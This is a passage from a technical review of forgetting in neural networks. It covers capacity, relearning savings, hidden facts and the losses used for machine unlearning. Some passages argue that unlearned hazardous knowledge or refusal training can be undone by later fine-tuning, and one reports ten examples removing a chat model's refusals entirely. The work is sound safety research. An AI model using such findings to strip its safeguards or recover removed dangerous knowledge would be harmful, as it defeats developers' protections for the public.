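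Broader comparisons are mixed too. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that after training on a few language pairs, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot substantially less about other pairs than one with 0.5 billion. *CapTrack* (2026), which pools results from several model families, reports no consistent relation between size and forgetting. Smaller models did clearly worse in how they cited sources, but for most other abilities, results varied by ability and training method.

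### Spare capacity

Marek and colleagues argue that a model's size affects forgetting because it determines how much room the model has left for new information. They cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could hold at most 3 megabytes. If pretraining has filled that space, the model can learn something new only by overwriting something old.

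They use the number of pretraining tokens per parameter as a rough indicator of how full a model is. Pretraining uses computing power most efficiently at about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. To get a small model that is cheap to run, developers train it for much longer, on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

Marek and colleagues pretrained two 6-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on English text. The model pretrained on less data improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one pretrained on more data improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Changing the strength of the penalty only traded that model's performance in one language for its performance in the other.

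In further runs, they fine-tuned models until each reached the same loss on Spanish, the new task. Among models of the same size, those with longer pretraining forgot more English. Among models of different sizes that started with the same loss on English, the larger ones forgot less. This fits the capacity account, but larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so they had also been trained on less text. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the amount of text. With a strong penalty, the small and heavily trained models never reached the target loss on Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data.

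Replay reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did. In a similar experiment with mathematical text, larger models forgot less both with and without replay, but replay removed most of the forgetting at any size. When the original data are unavailable, Marek and colleagues use text from a frozen copy of the model, saved before the new training. The copy generates this text freely from only an opening marker. They then penalise the new version whenever its predictions on that text differ from the copy's.

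This self-generated replay worked well in their tests. A model with 2 million parameters learned to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With replay it kept all the earlier tasks, which it otherwise forgot completely. Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with almost no drop in its scores on three tests of general knowledge. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text that their models had written, but the text wasn't varied enough to help much, so the method's success may depend on the prompts. Marek and colleagues also inferred capacity from model size and loss rather than measuring stored information directly, and most of their other models had at most 46 million parameters.

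Lack of room can't explain the losses that Riemer and colleagues saw. A thousand short examples contain very little information compared with what 14 billion parameters can hold, and the penalty removed most of the forgetting while leaving most of the learning. Models in one family also tend to be trained on similar amounts of text, so the larger ones have fewer tokens per parameter and more room, yet here they forgot more. Capacity sets the minimum that a model has to forget, but careless training can also destroy knowledge that the model had room to keep.

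### Rare tasks and weaker interference

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, describe in more detail how the contents of a model compete for space. They analyse a simplified network that learns many tasks at once and has room for N features, where N is its width. Each feature has a utility,

u = π × λ,

where π is the share of the training examples that belong to the feature's task and λ is how much the feature reduces the error on that task. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

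Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038 for the common task's first five features. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks fifth overall. A network of width four therefore learns only the common task's four strongest features and nothing of the rare task, although it could easily have learned the rare task alone. A network of width five also has room for the rare task's strongest feature.

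Width also affects whether a rare feature survives between the occasions on which it appears in the data. The common tasks change the network only to the extent that it hasn't yet captured them. Huang and colleagues show that the size of their combined gradient is at most

2 √(λ₁ δ),

where λ₁ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features and δ is the part of those tasks that the network still fails to capture. If δ falls to a hundredth of its value, the limit falls to a tenth. In a wide network, the common tasks soon leave little to correct, so their updates become too weak to overwrite anything else. In a narrow one they keep pushing. With the numbers above, a network of width four might briefly pick up the rare feature, but the common task's fourth feature, with its utility of 0.059, would eventually push it out.

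To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a number of steps and then presented many examples at once, keeping its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks learned a little from each burst and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept much of what they learned and built on it.

They then pretrained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens and say how any two compared. Examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned when examples were rarest, and they also solved examples they had not seen in training. The models learned the task less well when the same number of examples came in widely spaced bursts, which suggests that they forgot some of it between bursts.

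The gradients matched this account. Huang and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity (the gradient inner product scaled to between −1 and 1) between the update from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the artificial task. In a 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the task at random. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.00008 and varied much less. These figures cover only the neurons most involved in the task.

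This is good evidence that larger models suffer less interference during pretraining, and it is consistent with the more orthogonal class representations that Ramasesh and colleagues found in larger image models. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning. The rare task in these experiments always came back, after a gap of at most 100 batches in the language model tests, whereas fine-tuning may never return to an old subject. Also, the common tasks had weak gradients only because the model had already mastered them. Fine-tuning on something the model has not yet learned, such as a chemistry course, can produce large and consistent gradients.

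### How much the features change

Width may also reduce forgetting by changing how a network learns. A network can fit new data mainly by recombining features it already has, which researchers call lazy training, or by changing the features themselves, which they call rich training or feature learning. In a common setup, widening a network also makes its training lazier. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of width from the effect of laziness in *The Importance of Being Lazy*. They scaled the outputs and learning rate differently in some networks, which kept the amount of feature learning the same at every width.

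On split CIFAR-10, wider networks forgot less under the common set-up but not under the alternative. Graldi and colleagues then varied the amount of feature learning directly. Forgetting stayed low up to about a tenth of the full amount and then rose steeply. Beyond that point, extra width did not help. The best amount of feature learning was higher when the tasks were more alike, because features learned for one task then also suited the next.

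Their account resolves an older disagreement about networks trained from scratch. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that wider networks forget less, but Wenger and colleagues had found that this advantage vanishes with longer training. Graldi and colleagues repeated the longer training and found that it moved the networks further from the lazy regime. The same effect may have contributed to the results of Ramasesh and colleagues, who trained their ResNets from scratch for 15,000 steps per task in at least one experiment but needed only about 500 steps for most pretrained models. Pretrained features already suit many kinds of image, so a short fine-tuning run may hardly need to change them. However, Graldi and colleagues did not test pretrained networks, and their data sets were small.

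### Early training and later learning

Old training can also get in the way of new learning. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) calls this primacy bias. Harwani and Zheng trained small image networks on pictures with random labels, then mostly on properly labelled ones, and compared them with networks given proper labels from the start. The wide networks caught up, but the narrow ones never did, however long they trained. In the narrow networks, many of the units that responded most strongly to the early data were also among the most active on the later data. This overlap generally declined as width increased.

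Networks of all sizes ended up with low accuracy on the randomly labelled pictures. The early training therefore still affected what the narrow networks could learn, even after they no longer showed what they had learned from it.

In language models, the advantage of size disappeared when the data grew along with the model. Harwani and Zheng pretrained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and then mainly on English. At all three sizes, they finished with a higher loss on English than models that had started with English. Part of the gap may arise because the comparison models trained on English in both halves, although Harwani and Zheng observed that each half was largely long enough for learning to level off. They gave larger models more text so that these would have as little spare capacity as smaller ones, so on the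 capacity account, size should bring little benefit.

### Whether long pretraining helps

Longer pretraining reduced forgetting in one study and increased it in another. Ramasesh and colleagues found that a vision transformer with 19.6 million parameters forgot less of task A the longer it was pretrained, from 50,000 steps up to 250,000. More varied pretraining data also helped, though a sixteenth of ImageNet-21k was enough to limit the loss to about 3%. Marek and colleagues found that a language model with 6 million parameters forgot more the longer it had trained, up to 100 billion tokens.

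The two studies measured the loss of different things. Ramasesh and colleagues measured the loss of task A, which the model learned after pretraining. Longer pretraining supplied better features for this task, and learning its five classes of photograph takes little capacity. Marek and colleagues measured the loss of knowledge from pretraining. Longer pretraining gave their model more of this knowledge to lose and left less capacity for learning Spanish. Ramasesh and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet-21k fit this distinction, because models that kept task A almost perfectly could still lose much of what they had learned in pretraining.

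The amount of pretraining may matter too. As it increases, forgetting could first decline because the features improve, then rise as the model approaches capacity. Nobody has shown such a curve in a single set of experiments, and Ramasesh and colleagues did not measure how close their models were to capacity. Marek and colleagues' results are more relevant to pretraining knowledge in a small, heavily trained language model. The image results may be the better guide to a skill learned in a brief round of fine-tuning, although there has been little direct testing of this in language models.

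### When size reduces forgetting

Larger size most clearly reduces forgetting when a model has had broad pretraining but its training data hasn't grown in proportion to its size. The model then has spare capacity, and its features for different subjects are likely to overlap less. If developers scale the data with the model, much of this advantage may disappear. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how readily a model will forget. A heavily trained model with 8 billion parameters could have less room for new material than a lightly trained one with 3 billion.

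A model's capacity limits how little it can forget, and that minimum is lower in a larger model. Later training can keep forgetting near the minimum by using a learning rate that suits the model, replay, or a penalty on changed outputs. Without such measures, a larger model can forget as much as a smaller one or more, as the Qwen experiments show. Forgetting also depends on how different the new material is. Even the largest vision transformer lost over a third of its accuracy on ImageNet-21k after training on house numbers, compared with a tenth after training on photographs.

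The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from small models. The capacity experiments rarely went beyond 46 million parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison at matched performance stopped at 14 billion, well short of the largest models in use. Forgetting may not have varied with size in their comparison because all three models had enough capacity for chemistry. If so, an even larger model would not forget less unless its training also changed.

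## Knowledge that remains after a model stops showing it

The studies of model size measured forgetting by a drop in test scores or a rise in loss, neither of which shows whether knowledge was erased or suppressed. The same problem arose in nineteenth-century research on human memory, and the solution was to measure how much effort it took to relearn forgotten material.

### Savings, from word lists to neural networks

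Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), observed that ideas left to themselves fade until even a deliberate effort recovers them only in part. To measure what remained, he learned a list until he could repeat it, waited for anything from several minutes to several days, and learned it again. Relearning took fewer trials. The savings can be expressed as a share of the original effort:

savings = (trials to learn − trials to relearn) / trials to learn.

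If a list takes 20 readings to learn and 12 to relearn a week later, the savings are 8/20, or 40%, even if the learner could not recall any items before relearning it.

Hetherington and Seidenberg were the first to apply the measure to neural networks. They rebuilt McCloskey and Cohen's addition network and trained it on the ones and then on the twos, for 40 passes each, after which it got most of the ones wrong. They then trained it on a mixture of the ones and the threes, which it had never seen. Over the first 25 passes, averaged across ten runs, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A fresh network trained only on the mixture learned both sets about equally well, so the advantage must have come from the earlier training on the ones.

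Most of the network's speed in relearning the ones had nothing to do with remembering them. It answered 12.5% of the ones correctly before retraining, 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five, but it did about as well on the threes over those first five passes. Presumably it had already learned something about addition in general. The savings appeared only when the ones were compared with the threes over a longer stretch of training.

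Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that a few reminders could prevent most of the forgetting McCloskey and Cohen had reported. Training a word-pronunciation network 20 times in a row on "pint" increased its error on "tint", but two further trials on "tint" brought the error below its original level. They also trained a network on addition, phasing in new problems while phasing out old ones. It still answered 91% of the problems involving 1 correctly 35 passes after it had last trained on them. Savings, the faster relearning of forgotten material, help a network keep what it learned, but they also mean that a small amount of later training could undo a developer's attempt to make it forget.

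### Savings on a single fact

A language model can relearn a fact quickly without having retained it if the name, the answer or the form of the question is already familiar. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) separated these possibilities using 576 invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. The facts covered six relations, each with eight possible answers.

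Zhou fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, so that the same fact had a different training history in different copies. In the LEARNED history, the model was trained on the fact itself, for example that Myrorak's element was zoridium. In the CONTROL history, it was trained on text that mentioned Myrorak and zoridium just as often but never together, such as Myrorak's registry code and the fact that Dalooq's element was zoridium. In the WRONG history, it was trained on the statement that Myrorak's element was queltrium. The main experiment compared LEARNED with CONTROL, and a second one added WRONG.

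Every copy then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 other new facts, without replay. After 100 steps of this, Zhou retrained the copies on one original fact at a time, using two sentences that stated it. The measure of knowledge was the log-odds of the correct answer,

L = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer out of the eight candidates. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 0.4 nats separate a probability of 50% from one of about 60%. For each history, Zhou subtracted the starting value of L from its value after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates and averaged the gains. The savings are the gain under LEARNED minus the gain under CONTROL.

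On the 192 facts set aside for the final test, the savings averaged 0.177 nats, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.19. The three runs gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. The advantage peaked at around two updates and had almost disappeared by sixteen, when the model knew most facts whatever their history.

Practice with the question does not seem to explain the result. Copies with the WRONG history had practised answering the same question, but they relearned no faster than CONTROL (a difference of −0.002 nats). This comparison is imperfect because the wrong answer may compete with the right one and cancel out some benefit of the practice.

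Zhou also converted the savings into training effort. Facts from a separate pool that the model had never seen took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 90%. The LEARNED facts got there about 0.69 of an update sooner than the CONTROL facts, which is about 18% of the updates needed to teach a fact from nothing. The fractions come from interpolating between the steps at which Zhou tested. This conversion is less certain than the main result because its confidence interval included zero in one of the three runs. It also does not subtract the histories' different starting points, so some of the 18% may reflect knowledge the model was still showing.

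The model had only partly forgotten the facts when relearning began, with LEARNED still ahead of CONTROL by 0.38 to 0.43 nats. Zhou tried to push the forgetting further by training in wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This narrowed the gap to 0.09 nats but damaged the model so badly that any savings measured afterward would have been meaningless. The savings stayed positive after two statistical adjustments for the remaining gap. Between steps 50 and 250 of the stream, they held at around 0.18 to 0.21 nats while the visible gap shrank and partly reopened, so visible forgetting was a poor guide to how much the earlier learning still helped. These results come from one fairly small model, one relearning recipe and invented facts.

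Zhou planned to compare models with different training histories at a point where their outputs matched, using a threshold of 0.03 for the distance between their answer probabilities. This failed because two models with the same history, differing only in the random seed, were already about 0.04 apart. The same problem affects comparisons between an unlearned model and a reference model that was never exposed to the removed knowledge. Such comparisons need several training runs of each model, or ordinary variation between runs could be mistaken for a trace of that knowledge.

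Even after nearly complete forgetting, a model can relearn faster than one that never had the knowledge. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on French, German or English and then switched them abruptly to another of the three, to imitate children who lose their first language after an international adoption. In models switched from German to French, accuracy at predicting the next word fragment in German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates. That was barely above the 25.4% that the decoder, the part that turns processed sound into text, scored on scrambled input. Even so, models relearned their lost language 14% faster than models that had never heard it. They also did better than models whose first language had been a related one.

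The traces were mainly in the first four of the twelve layers that process the sound, and replacing the earliest layers with those of a model without the early exposure removed much of the advantage. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early layers resist change because so much else depends on them. Some of the apparent loss may have come from their test, which paired the changing sound layers with the original German decoder. That decoder may no longer have been able to decode their output.

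### Facts that survive a collapse in accuracy

Savings are evidence that something useful remains, but they don't establish that the fact itself does. A stronger test is to retrain a model on some of the old facts and then test it on others that the retraining could not have supplied. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as birthday, university and employer, and then trained it to answer questions about those people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

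To find out whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Its test accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this 150 steps into training on the new people, and to 96% when they did it at the end of that training. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the weights must have held almost all of the facts throughout.

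Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model kept its knowledge but lost its task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Freezing the layers nearest the input raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. None of the other methods they tried without stored data exceeded 22%.

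The same researchers saw a similar reversal in safety training. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that taught it to be an absolutely obedient assistant cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also pass.

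O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, looked for traces of forgotten knowledge without retraining. They taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. When each lesson repeated a single statement, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after the last lesson. When each lesson used 24 varied examples, it could answer 46%. The improvement came from the later lessons. In a separate experiment, using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of an earlier fact by 37.6 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact had no clear effect.

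In the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In these cases, O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability the model still assigned to a sentence stating that fact. A median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, so the newer fact may have interfered with the old one.

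This is suggestive, but O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the facts. Training on more statements in the same format might also keep the sentence probable without preserving the fact. The lessons also did some general damage. After twenty lessons with varied examples, the model's average score on an unrelated set of 100 questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### A shift that hides many facts at once

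If the facts survive, something must be keeping them out of the answers. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which this obstruction disappears on its own. They pretrained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, with each set's answers drawn from a different half of a list. They then taught it about new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, and then declined slowly without recovering again.

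Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which the input for fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ.

Here μ is a component that all the inputs share, such as the wording of the question, eᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much they share. The network turns each input into a hidden state, a list of internal values from which it reads the answer. Training on the new facts moves the hidden state of every old fact at a rate of about

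−α × (average error gradient of the new facts).

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together. The new answers lie in one half of the list, so the shift favors that half. Suppose the network gives the correct old answer a score of 5, an incorrect old answer 3 and a new answer 2. A shift that adds 4 to the new answer's score raises it to 6, the highest of the three. But the correct old answer still scores higher than the incorrect one, and undoing the shift would make it the top answer again.

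The recovery depends on a normalization layer, which rescales every hidden state to the same length. When the part of the hidden state shared across facts grows, this rescaling shrinks the part specific to each fact. This does no harm at first, while the network's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the network has learned the right ones, the large shared part weakens them, and training reverses its growth. Meanwhile, smaller changes that differ from fact to fact build up and cause the slow, lasting decline.

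Palit and colleagues found support for this account when they removed the shift by subtracting the average change in the output scores of the old facts. In the small language model, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model with about a billion weights, and removed the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size restored none.

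The facts did not always return without this step. In OLMo they recovered when the new facts were arbitrary pairings of invented people with real companies, cities and so on, but never when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products. The kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shift remained useful and training did not reverse it. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model and expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data.

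### Relearning part of what was lost

In the test by Zheng and colleagues, retraining on half of the old questions restored the other half. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, had shown the same kind of recovery decades earlier, using random pairs that had no common task to relearn. They taught a network with 100 hidden units 100 pairs of random patterns, each ten binary digits long. Training on five new pairs then made the network worse at recalling the old ones. When Hinton and Plaut retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, its recall of the other 50 at first improved almost as much. This happened even when they retrained it on only ten.

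Their explanation is that each pair depends on many weights, and each weight affects many pairs. Retraining on some pairs pushes the weights back towards their old values, which suit the other pairs too. They compared this to correcting photographs from an out-of-focus camera. The difference between one blurred photograph and an earlier sharp one of the same scene gives a correction that also sharpens the camera's other blurred photographs.

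The shared digits make the effect unusually strong. For random inputs of zeros and ones in a network without hidden units, Hinton and Plaut calculated that a very small step of retraining on one pair gives another pair, on average, 0.25 of the benefit of retraining on it directly. If 50 of 100 pairs are retrained, and the benefit from a pair's own retraining counts as 1, each pair left out gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. Each retrained pair gains 1 from itself and 0.25 from each of the other 49, or 13.25. The ratio of 0.94 agreed with their simulations. With inputs that average to zero, two random patterns have little in common, and the transfer between pairs shrinks as the network gets larger. In every case, the transfer also shrinks as retraining proceeds.

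### The geometry of partial relearning

In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) worked out what happens when the retraining runs to completion. Their model is a network with d weights and a single output w · x, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. The original weights w₀ give the right output for every association. Forgetting adds a random drift v, equally likely to point in any direction, so the weights become w₁ = w₀ + v. The network then relearns n of the associations.

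Each relearned association requires w · xᵢ to equal a given value yᵢ. If no input is a linear combination of the others, each condition removes one dimension from the set of possible weights, so the weights that satisfy all n conditions form a flat set with d − n dimensions. With two weights and one association, this set is a line. The original weights w₀ satisfied all the associations, so they lie in this set.

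The gradient of the squared error is a sum of multiples of the inputs xᵢ, so training can move the weights only along the n directions that those inputs span. Stone and Jupp prove that gradient descent therefore ends at the point of the flat set nearest to the starting weights w₁, which is the orthogonal projection of w₁ onto that set. Training removes the part of v that lies along the n directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

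A random drift has, on average, a share n/d of its squared length in any given n directions. The new weights w₂ therefore satisfy

average |w₂ − w₀|² = (1 − n/d) |v|².

With d = 100 and n = 40, 60% of the squared distance remains, and the distance itself falls by about 23%.

Associations outside the relearned group also improve. For one of these with input x, the squared error after forgetting is (x · v)², which averages |x|²|v|²/d if x also points in a random direction. Relearning reduces this error by an average of n|x|²|v|²/d², according to Stone and Jupp's second theorem. Dividing the average reduction by the average error gives n/d, so the average error on the associations that were not relearned also falls by 40% in the example. In Stone and Jupp's simulations with 100 weights and 100 associations, relearning 50 removed about half of the error on the other 50, which matches the formula.

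This is an average, and a particular association can get worse. Suppose a network has two weights that were both zero before they drifted. Relearning an association with input (1, 0) returns the first weight to zero. Another association, which is not retrained, has input (0.6, 0.8). If the drift was (1, 1), relearning reduces this second association's squared error from 1.96 to 0.64. If the drift was (1, −1), the two changes had almost cancelled each other, and relearning raises the error from 0.04 to 0.64. Averaged over the four drifts in which each weight moves by 1 in either direction, the error falls from 1 to 0.64. Stone and Jupp found that for random pairs of associations in a network with two weights, relearning one has a 68% chance of helping the other. The chance approaches certainty in large networks if the numbers of relearned and untrained associations grow in proportion to the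 number of weights.

Spare weights weaken the effect. Relearning 90 associations removes 90% of the average error on the others in a network of 100 weights, but only 9% in a network of 1,000. A language model has billions of weights, and if its forgetting were random drift in all of them, a short fine-tuning run could reverse very little of it. So the strong recoveries in real models must rely on directions that many facts share. Hinton and Plaut's zeros and ones shared such a direction, as did the facts that Palit and colleagues hid with a single shift.

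The original weights, w₀, also have to fit the retraining material. Stone and Jupp prove that learning n new associations restores the old ones less, on average, than relearning n of the old ones. The weights that fit the new associations form a different flat set, which generally doesn't contain w₀. Training still removes the same share of the drift, but it also adds the shift that w₀ would need to fit the new associations. If |v|² is 1 and that shift has a squared length of 0.1, the final squared distance from w₀ in the example is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, which is still an improvement. If the shift has a squared length of 0.5, the total is 1.1, and the network ends up further from w₀ than it was before retraining.

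### Training on an unrelated task

Harvey and Stone (1995) argue in *Unicycling Helps Your French* that training a network on a task it has never learned can also bring back old associations for a while. The projection argument doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the original weights also solve the new task. Harvey and Stone use a geometric argument instead. Forgetting has moved the weights from their original point A to a random point on a sphere of radius r around A. They assume that training on the new task moves the weights in a straight line toward a point C, at distance D from A. If this line starts by passing through the inside of the sphere, the weights at first get closer to A.

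The path moves closer to A at first unless the drift pointed well towards C. More exactly, this happens if the cosine of the angle between the drift and the direction from A to C is less than r/D. When the number of dimensions d is large, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d in size. With 100 weights and C five times as far from A as the network is, the limit is 0.2 and the typical cosine is 0.1, so about 98% of random drifts meet the condition.

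The improvement is small, though. If the drift is at right angles to the direction of C, the network's squared distance to A falls by at most 1/26, or about 4%. Training all the way to C leaves the network five times as far from A as when it started.

Harvey and Stone tested the idea on a network like Hinton and Plaut's. They taught it 100 associations, damaged these by training it on five others, and then trained it on five more. Performance on the original associations had improved after one pass in 63.4% of 380 runs, but that share fell below half within a few passes. When they instead damaged the network with random noise of about the same size, the share was 65.3% after one pass and stayed above half for all 50 passes. They report how often performance improved but not by how much. The difference between the two experiments suggests that forgetting caused by training does not behave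 like random drift.

### From random drift to unlearning

None of these three papers deals with unlearning, so applying their geometry to it is an inference. The share 1 − n/d is an average over all possible directions, so it does not apply to unlearning, where a developer chooses the change to damage some associations and spare others. The projection still applies. If the developer's change is u instead of a random v, later training on the retain set removes whatever part of u lies along the retain set's inputs.

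How much dangerous knowledge returns when a model is retrained on the knowledge it was meant to keep depends on how the unlearning was done. Suppose the retained association has input (1, 0), the dangerous one has input (0.6, 0.8), and the original weights solve both. A crude method moves the weights one unit along the dangerous input, by (0.6, 0.8). This creates a squared error of 1 on the dangerous association and 0.36 on the retained one. Retraining on the retained association then returns the first weight to its original value. The remaining change is (0, 0.8), and the squared error on the dangerous association drops to 0.41. The retraining has reversed more than half of the unlearning without using the dangerous association.

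A more careful method moves the weights by (0, 1.25). The squared error on the dangerous association is again 1, but the loss on the retained association stays at its minimum. Its gradient is therefore zero, and in the linear model no amount of further training on it pulls the weights back towards their original values. This method is possible only if the dangerous input is not a linear combination of the retained inputs. If it is, any change to the weights that keeps all the retained associations also keeps the dangerous one.

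Later training rarely consists of the retain set alone. It may include general biology text that the original model predicted well and the developer never checked after unlearning. If unlearning made the model worse at predicting that text, training on it repairs the damage and should move the weights back toward their values before unlearning, even if the retain set shows no damage. Text that was also new to the original model is closer to Stone and Jupp's case of new associations, and could move the weights toward those values or away from them.

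The hidden shift that Palit and colleagues found suggests another way dangerous knowledge could survive unlearning, though their paper didn't test this one either. Training a model to give the same refusal to every dangerous question might change its weights by adding a shift shared across those questions, while leaving the individual facts intact underneath. In their experiments, a shift went away by itself only when the model had to learn a separate answer for each new fact. Refusal training never requires that, so the shift could look stable throughout the training and still be easy to remove afterwards.

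Real networks are not linear, and their training seldom reaches an exact minimum, so even a careful unlearning method may leave a small pull toward the old knowledge. But the linear model predicts that harmless later training will restore the most knowledge where unlearning most damaged the network's performance on that same harmless data. Experiments on unlearned image classifiers and language models can test this prediction.

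## What unlearning changes inside a model

The loss function largely determines how much harmless knowledge an unlearning method disturbs. Most unlearning experiments on language models use one of four loss functions. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and negative preference optimization (NPO) act on the model's output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on its activations, the internal values that each layer passes to the next.

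### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. It lowers

L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the actual continuation y of a text x. This is the usual loss with its sign reversed. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the hope is that reversing the training on the forget set will roughly undo what the model learned from it.

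However, the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can keep lowering L_GA long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model quickly loses its other abilities and writes gibberish.

Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set:

L_GD = L_GA + λ × (average over the retain set of −log p(y | x)).

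The new term rises when the model gets worse at predicting the retain set, and λ sets the term's weight. Adding the term usually helps, but L_GA still has no lower limit. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used this term while making a small classifier unlearn part of its data, the classifier's predictions on the retain set still kept drifting away from those of a retrained model.

Both methods also penalise every token of the forget set, including common words that the model needs everywhere. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, blame this for much of the general damage. General damage also occurred when dangerous knowledge was the target in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). Gradient ascent brought scores on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, close to random guessing, but substantially lowered scores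 on the general test MMLU in both models.

### How NPO slows down

NPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning. It lowers

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β),

where p is the current probability of the forget text, p_ref is the frozen copy's probability and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, for each example, by

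W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β).

W is 1 at the start, when p equals p_ref, and shrinks towards zero as p falls far below p_ref, so an example that the model no longer predicts stops affecting the model's weights. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 for much longer and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers to a dangerous question and gives the right one the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a score. The slope of log p with respect to s is 1 − p. With a learning rate of 1, each step of gradient ascent lowers s by 1 − p, and each step of NPO lowers it by W(1 − p). A harmless question shares some weights with the dangerous one, so its score falls by a tenth as much. Both scores start at 2, and β is 1. The probabilities of the right answers then change as follows:

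| Steps | Gradient ascent, dangerous | Gradient ascent, harmless | NPO, dangerous | NPO, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 14 | 3% | 81% | 18% | 84% |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 24% | 2% | 80% |
| 60 | under 0.1% | 4% | 1% | 79% |

After 14 steps, gradient ascent has nearly eliminated the dangerous answer with little damage to the harmless one. But 1 − p is now close to 1, so its later steps are the largest. They barely change the dangerous answer's probability, but they ruin the harmless answer. NPO takes longer to reach the same point and then almost stops. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple classifier. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

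They also tested both methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, using TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to imitating a retrained model at the sixth step and then got much worse. When it had to forget 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed a statistical test of similarity to the retrained model while keeping most other abilities. The model then gave fluent answers, phrased as before but with the wrong details. However, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) left NPO out of their TOFU results in *Erase or Hide?* because it tended to make their model collapse.

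### Pushing activations in a random direction

Li and colleagues replaced the unlearning method in the early version of their WMDP paper with RMU. They pick a random direction u once and keep it fixed. Training then lowers

L_RMU = average over forget tokens of ‖h − c u‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖².

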